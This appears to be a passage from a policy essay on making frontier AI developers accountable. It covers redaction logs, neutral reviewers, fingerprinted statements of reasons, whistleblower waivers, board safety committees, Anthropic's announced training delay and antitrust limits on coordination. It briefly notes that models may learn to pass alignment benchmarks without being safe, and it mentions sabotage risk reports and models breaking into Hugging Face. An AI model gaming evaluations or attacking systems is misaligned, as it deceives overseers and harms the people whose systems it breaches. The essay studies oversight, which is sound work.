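Most of these safeguards assume that a competent person who reads the secret can tell whether the organisation's account is right. That was largely true in the CIA case, where dated cables could settle many of the factual disputes.

Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026, argues that the danger of losing control of AI is different, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A developer may report good results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model does what people intend, but training may only have taught the model to pass them. Companies' claims about safety are also too vague to verify or disprove. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test, but not that the test measures the danger. Cotra therefore thinks the priority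 is to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

She expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's safety practices to try them, which seldom happens now because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could join in. Readers could judge the evaluators by their methods and evidence, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

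The last benefit partly answers Sagar's worry about capture. Cotra accepts that outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that companies will redact some intellectual property. She cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example of what is possible. METR published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

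The best reply is that private review already improves decisions, and some decisions can't wait for a mature science. Deeks (2019) argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* that officials who must give reasons make better decisions and face some constraint, even if the reasons stay classified. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report supports this, because it led the company to fix parts of the report's text. A regulator who has to decide next week whether a model is safe to release needs the full records now, including those that would help a competitor or a foreign spy if made public.

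Private review therefore works well for urgent decisions and for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a company followed its own framework. It works much less well when experts disagree about what the evidence means, because the few readers the company admits may all make the same mistake. Cotra's case is strongest for test results and incident records, which a developer can often publish without revealing how it trains its models. It is weaker for training methods, because the detail that would let a competitor copy a safety technique may also reveal how the model works. The case is harder to apply to the analysis of research bottlenecks that Anthropic removed from METR's report. That analysis bears on how soon much more capable models might arrive, but it could also help a rival decide where to invest.

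## Which accountability mechanisms need the state and which a firm can adopt

Anthropic could have published the evidence it removed from METR's November report without asking the government, because the secrets were its own, but it could not have made OpenAI or Google publish theirs. Anthropic could also promise to describe its redactions honestly, but only the state could fine it for lying about them.

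A mechanism needs state power if it has to do at least one of four things:

- work on a firm that refuses to cooperate;
- punish lies;
- override a contract or property right that its holder wants to keep;
- bind rival firms at the same time.

A firm can adopt any other mechanism by itself. It still relies on state courts to enforce contracts, but contract and company law already exist. The firm can therefore bind itself now, without waiting for the legislation that a new subpoena power or penalty would require.

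| Mechanism | Who can create it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding records by subpoena | State | The firm may refuse to hand them over |
| Stopping a training run by order | State | The firm may want to continue |
| Fines for false safety claims | State | A firm will not reliably punish its own lies |
| Publishing a secret against its owner's wishes | State | Publication overrides a property right |
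| Immunity for employees who reveal trade secrets | State | Immunity overrides the owner's right to sue |
| Yearly audits of all large developers | State | The duty has to reach developers that would never hire an auditor |
| A waiting period for the whole industry | State | It has to bind rivals at once |
| An evaluator's right to publish its conclusions | Firm | The firm can let others use its own information |
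| A log of every redaction | Firm | The firm knows what it removed and why |
| A neutral reader for disputed redactions | Firm | Two parties can agree to accept a third party's ruling |
| Dates for later release | Firm | An owner can give up a secret whenever it likes |
| A register of dated reasons | Firm | It needs only software and a place to publish |
| A waiver of contract claims against safety reports | Firm | The firm can give up its own right to sue |
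| A board body with power over safety decisions | Firm | Company law lets owners divide up authority |

Firms can adopt some mechanisms voluntarily, and states can also require them. For example, Anthropic invited METR to examine it, and Illinois will require an audit starting in 2028. Voluntary examination reaches only the developers that agree to it, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to agree.

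### Letting an evaluator publish

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave a zero to every developer it scored on whether they had promised not to interfere with outside testers' findings. By September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

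According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto the findings of the METR team in its offices, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what belongs in them. A category such as "training information" can therefore cover as much as Anthropic wants.

A firm can also withdraw from an evaluation before there is anything to publish. In METR's pilot study of four developers in early 2026, any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. To make the right to publish binding, a firm could sign a fixed-term contract that it can end only if the evaluator commits a serious breach. The evaluator would keep the right to report what it had already seen and to announce that the firm had ended the work. The pilot study already had a useful rule that METR would send the companies a draft a week before publication for their information, not for their approval.

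The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, but some of the remedies under discussion would weaken the evaluators. Reuters reports that these include having a company's employees watch the embedded team and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An employee may be less candid with a colleague in the room, and an evaluator confined to one lab can't learn what rival labs already know. An evaluation organization could keep a separate team for each developer and let one or two senior people, bound by stricter rules, compare the teams' findings.

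### Redaction logs and neutral readers

For every passage a firm removes, a useful redaction log gives the position and length, the type of harm that disclosure would cause, whether any conclusion depends on the passage, and a release date. Anthropic came close to this in its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, where each of the five redactions had a footnote. METR checked all five against the full text in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that part of another redacted passage could be made public with little harm.

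The pilot study's record of redactions was less complete. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it let companies remove some interesting supporting details without noting the removal. METR made those choices in good faith, but readers could not tell how much was missing.

A neutral reader would settle disputes over the log. The firm and the evaluator could jointly choose someone with legal experience, such as a retired judge, and give that person a technical adviser. They would agree in advance on what would justify a redaction and pay the fee up front. Their contract could let the evaluator publish any passage whose redaction the reader rejects, so a firm that wanted to stop publication would have to go to court. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, American courts generally uphold an arbitrator's decision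 unless the process was corrupt or unfair, or the arbitrator exceeded their powers.

Ruling on every redaction could take too long, so the reader might check only a sample. Suppose a log has 40 redactions, 8 of them unjustified, and the reader picks 10 at random to examine. The chance that the sample includes at least one unjustified redaction is

1 − C(32,10) / C(40,10) = 1 − 64,512,240 / 847,660,528 ≈ 92 per cent.

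C(40,10) is the number of sets of 10 that the reader could draw from 40, and C(32,10) is the number drawn entirely from the 32 justified redactions. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing all eight unjustified ones, about 8 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 92 per cent. If the contract requires a review of the whole log after a single failure, the firm runs the same 92 per cent risk that all eight will come to light.

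Sampling is much worse at finding a single important redaction. If only one of the 40 is unjustified, the reader will miss it three times out of four, even if it hides the most alarming result in the report. A clean sample also doesn't prove that few redactions are unjustified, since a log with nine unjustified ones would still produce a clean sample about 5 per cent of the time. The firm can make detection less likely by adding trivial but justified redactions. If it adds 40, the chance that a sample of 10 catches any of the eight unjustified ones falls to 67 per cent. The reader should therefore examine every redaction that the evaluator considers important, and sample only the rest.

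Sampling the log cannot reveal material that was never entered in it, such as the internal evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. An evaluator with access to the firm's files could list what a report leaves out, and readers could treat each omission as a redaction.

Lawyers may advise the firm to keep the reasons in its log vague, because someone who sues over an accident could demand the log as evidence. A firm that loses a ruling can also decline to renew the arrangement. A multi-year contract only delays that decision, so it would take a law to make the arrangement permanent.

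### Dates for later release

American officials give each classified document a date or event for declassification, and a firm could do the same for its redactions. Amodei has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, many secrets that protect a competitive lead will lose most of their value within a year or two. A firm could release such secrets after 18 months by default, and ask the neutral reader for more time if it can show that its rivals still don't know a method. Instructions for making a weapon could stay redacted indefinitely.

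A developer could evade its own deadline, most simply by ignoring it, but also by repeatedly extending it or setting it so late that nobody can act on the information. To prevent this, the developer could deposit the full text with an independent law firm, under a contract that requires the law firm to publish it on the due date unless the neutral reader allows a delay. The evaluator should be a party to the contract, because otherwise the developer could tell the law firm, as its agent, to cancel publication.

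Even a document released promptly comes out too late to affect the original decision. If a new model appears every few months, an 18-month-old document describes a risk from several models ago. The document can still show whether the firm's reasons were honest, and executives may write more carefully if they know outsiders will read it.

### Fingerprints of a firm's reasons

A firm that publishes its reasons a year late could have rewritten them in the meantime. To show that it hasn't, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the reasons when it writes them, much as Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and solved it in print two years later. A standard algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the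 same string or to recover the text from it.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March 2027. That day it writes down why it considers the model safe enough and publishes the document's fingerprint in a newspaper or through an independent time-stamping service, since it could later alter its own website. On 1 March 2028 it publishes the document itself, and anyone can run the program on it and compare the result with the earlier fingerprint. If the two match, exactly this text existed by 1 March 2027, so the firm can't have added a warning after an accident or removed a claim that turned out to be wrong.

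The match doesn't show that the reasons were true, or that the executives who approved the release acted on them. A short statement also needs extra protection, because if the document contains only "threshold crossed" or "threshold not crossed", a rival can fingerprint both sentences and see which one matches. To prevent this, the firm should add a long random string to the document before fingerprinting it, and reveal the string only when it publishes the text.

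Selective release is a more serious weakness. On 1 March the developer could write a second document, in which it calls the tests inconclusive and says it accepted the risk in order to learn from careful use. It publishes both fingerprints. If nothing goes wrong, it reveals the confident document a year later. If there is an accident, it reveals the cautious one and claims to have been candid about the danger from the start. Either document will match its fingerprint. The trick works even better with forecasts, because eight documents cover every combination of three yes-or-no predictions, so one of them will have all three right.

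A register could stop a firm from sealing several statements about a decision and later opening only the favourable one. The firm would have to enter one statement for each decision of a certain kind, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. An outside body would number the entries, record the decision each one concerns and set a date for opening it. Each entry would include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody could later delete or insert an entry without causing a mismatch. A second statement about the same decision would be obvious, as would one that the firm failed to open on time. Medicine adopted registration for a similar reason. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients, because companies had published their favourable trials and withheld others.

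A register still depends on someone knowing which decisions should be in it. Anyone can see when a company releases a model without registering a statement, but only an insider or an embedded evaluator could notice that it had begun using a model internally without one. A fingerprint also can't force the company to publish the text, so the full document should go to the same law firm that holds the redacted passages. A company that expects to redact a document should fingerprint each paragraph separately, because with a single fingerprint, removing one line would make the whole document fail the comparison.

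### Waiving claims against safety reports

Statutory immunity protects employees whether or not their firm agrees, but a firm can offer some of the same protection itself. It can promise not to sue anyone for breach of contract over a good-faith report about a safety risk, even if the report reveals confidential information and describes nothing illegal. It could limit the promise to reports made to named recipients, such as a regulator, a legislative committee or the evaluator, who would have to keep any trade secrets confidential. The firm could then still argue in court that it takes reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

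A firm could evade the waiver by reading "safety risk" narrowly or by citing another reason for dismissing the employee. If the waiver is only a company policy, the firm can withdraw it, and it may never have given former employees an enforceable right. The waiver is more binding if the firm writes it into each employment and exit agreement, states that it lasts after the employee leaves, and allows no change without the employee's written consent. It should also cover retaliation and set a fixed payment for any breach, so that an employee doesn't have to prove the exact loss.

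However it drafts the waiver, the firm can give up only its own claims, so a supplier or customer whose secrets appear in the same document could still sue the employee. Prosecutors do not have to honour the waiver either, and only legislation can protect an employee from them.

### A board body with power over safety

Developers' safety frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision to pause a model. A firm can settle this by giving a board committee the power to approve or refuse large training runs and releases. Requiring the committee's consent is stronger than giving it a right to object, because managers then can't proceed without informing it. Its members should hold no shares in the company and have their own budget for staff. They could record their reasons for each decision in the register.

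A board's formal power can fail the first time the board uses it. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him, including Helen Toner, left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but had not given reasons that persuaded staff or investors.

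Managers can also weaken such a body by bringing it decisions too late to change or by appointing people who rarely disagree. Under Delaware law, a board that creates a committee by resolution can abolish it the same way. If the committee's powers are in the company's charter, changing them normally requires a shareholder vote as well. For stronger protection, the charter can create a special class of shares, held by an independent trust, whose rights cannot be changed without the trust's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, holds a special class of shares, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

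In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan and obtained commitments that its safety committee would remain under the nonprofit and could halt a model's release. Officials can press OpenAI to keep those commitments, but they would have no obvious way to enforce a purely internal rule.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and the passage appears in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and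 that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic could make this decision alone because it was willing to, and doing so broke no contract and took nobody's property. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes the decision among several voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". The essay does not commit Anthropic to delay any later model, and the company could have restarted early without breaking a law or contract.

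Outsiders could verify that Amodei had made the announcement, but very little else. Anthropic had not published a training schedule, so they had to trust that a run had been due to start in November. They also had to trust the stated reasons for the delay and the claims that there had been no incident and that Anthropic was now holding itself to a higher standard. A satellite image can show how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. The end of the delay may also be hard to detect, since developers can start pretraining without telling anyone and the public may not see the resulting model for months.

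The METR team in Anthropic's offices could check much of this against internal schedules, records of chip use and security plans. If Anthropic had also entered a fingerprint of its training plan in a register in October and published the plan with the announcement, readers could have confirmed that the planned start date was not made up. They would still have needed someone inside the company to confirm that the chips were not being used for the training anyway.

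The state gives one reason to believe the announcement, because investors could sue Anthropic if its chief executive knowingly lied to them about something important. The announcement seems to have mattered to them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day, although other news may have contributed.

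The six-week delay probably did little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate was that capabilities arrived two to three days later, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research during the six weeks, so its staff could keep looking for improvements to use in the later run.

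The forecasters expect more from another Anthropic step, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
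| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model. All the figures are medians of wide distributions and depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. The forecasters also favour pausing AI research as soon as possible, so they have a reason to find small measures inadequate. Their result of two to three days measures only time, so it understates the value of the delay if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal. Outsiders can't check whether it did that either.

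When Anthropic slowed some of its work in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

### What a firm loses by acting alone

A developer that delays a model can lose ground without slowing the industry by the same amount. If its nearest rival is four weeks behind and keeps working, a six-week delay puts the rival two weeks ahead but postpones the arrival of the more capable model by only four weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two labs would rather both slow down than both race. But a lab can take the lead by racing if the other slows, and falls behind by slowing if the other races, so both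 race.

In July 2026, employees of the companies described the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. About a month earlier, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing. It said the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the proposal was genuine.

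Most of the measures a firm can adopt by itself are far less of a burden than a delay. A redaction log, a waiver for safety reports and a register of reasons take lawyers' time and may cause embarrassment, but they give rivals almost nothing to copy, so competition is a weak excuse for not adopting them. Giving evaluators wide access carries some risk of leaks. Publishing training methods early, or waiting months to use a new model for research, gives up part of a firm's lead. Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, as one would expect if acting alone puts a firm at a disadvantage.

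In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but argues that a "race to the top", in which competition rewards caution, can counteract it. His second essay gives an example from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also considers the safety standards at the "top" of this race inadequate.

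The rise in Anthropic's share price is at least consistent with Amodei's view, and OpenAI also paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face. But recruits and investors can reward only what they can see, so a careful decision about an unannounced model will not attract imitators the way a published log or waiver may.

If acting alone is too expensive, developers could agree to act together, but antitrust law limits what they can agree. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements between competitors simply to limit output, without considering whether they had benefits, and customers who prove harm can recover three times their losses. Good intentions are not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other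 on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Suppose three developers agree to wait 60 days before using a new model for research. They would call this a safety standard, and courts are more lenient towards joint standards that competitors develop through a fair process. A customer could argue that the companies had agreed to delay better products, and it is unclear which argument would win. Exchanging launch dates or plans for training compute would be riskier still, because rivals could use that information to coordinate. Sharing a test for dangerous capabilities, or the details of an incident, is much easier to defend, but Cotra writes that labs have tried private programmes for sharing safety evidence and found them very difficult in practice.

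Developers have some lawful ways to coordinate. A company that slows down independently makes no agreement, and a rival may follow its public example. The Justice Department will say in advance whether it intends to challenge a joint plan, though its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Under the Defense Production Act, federal officials can sponsor voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and companies that follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. Competitors may also lobby together for a law restraining them all.

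If Congress imposed a waiting period, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei's proposed legislation would include such a period, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Lifland supports these measures but wants a longer wait. He also believes the United States would need an agreement with China, since American law does not bind Chinese developers.
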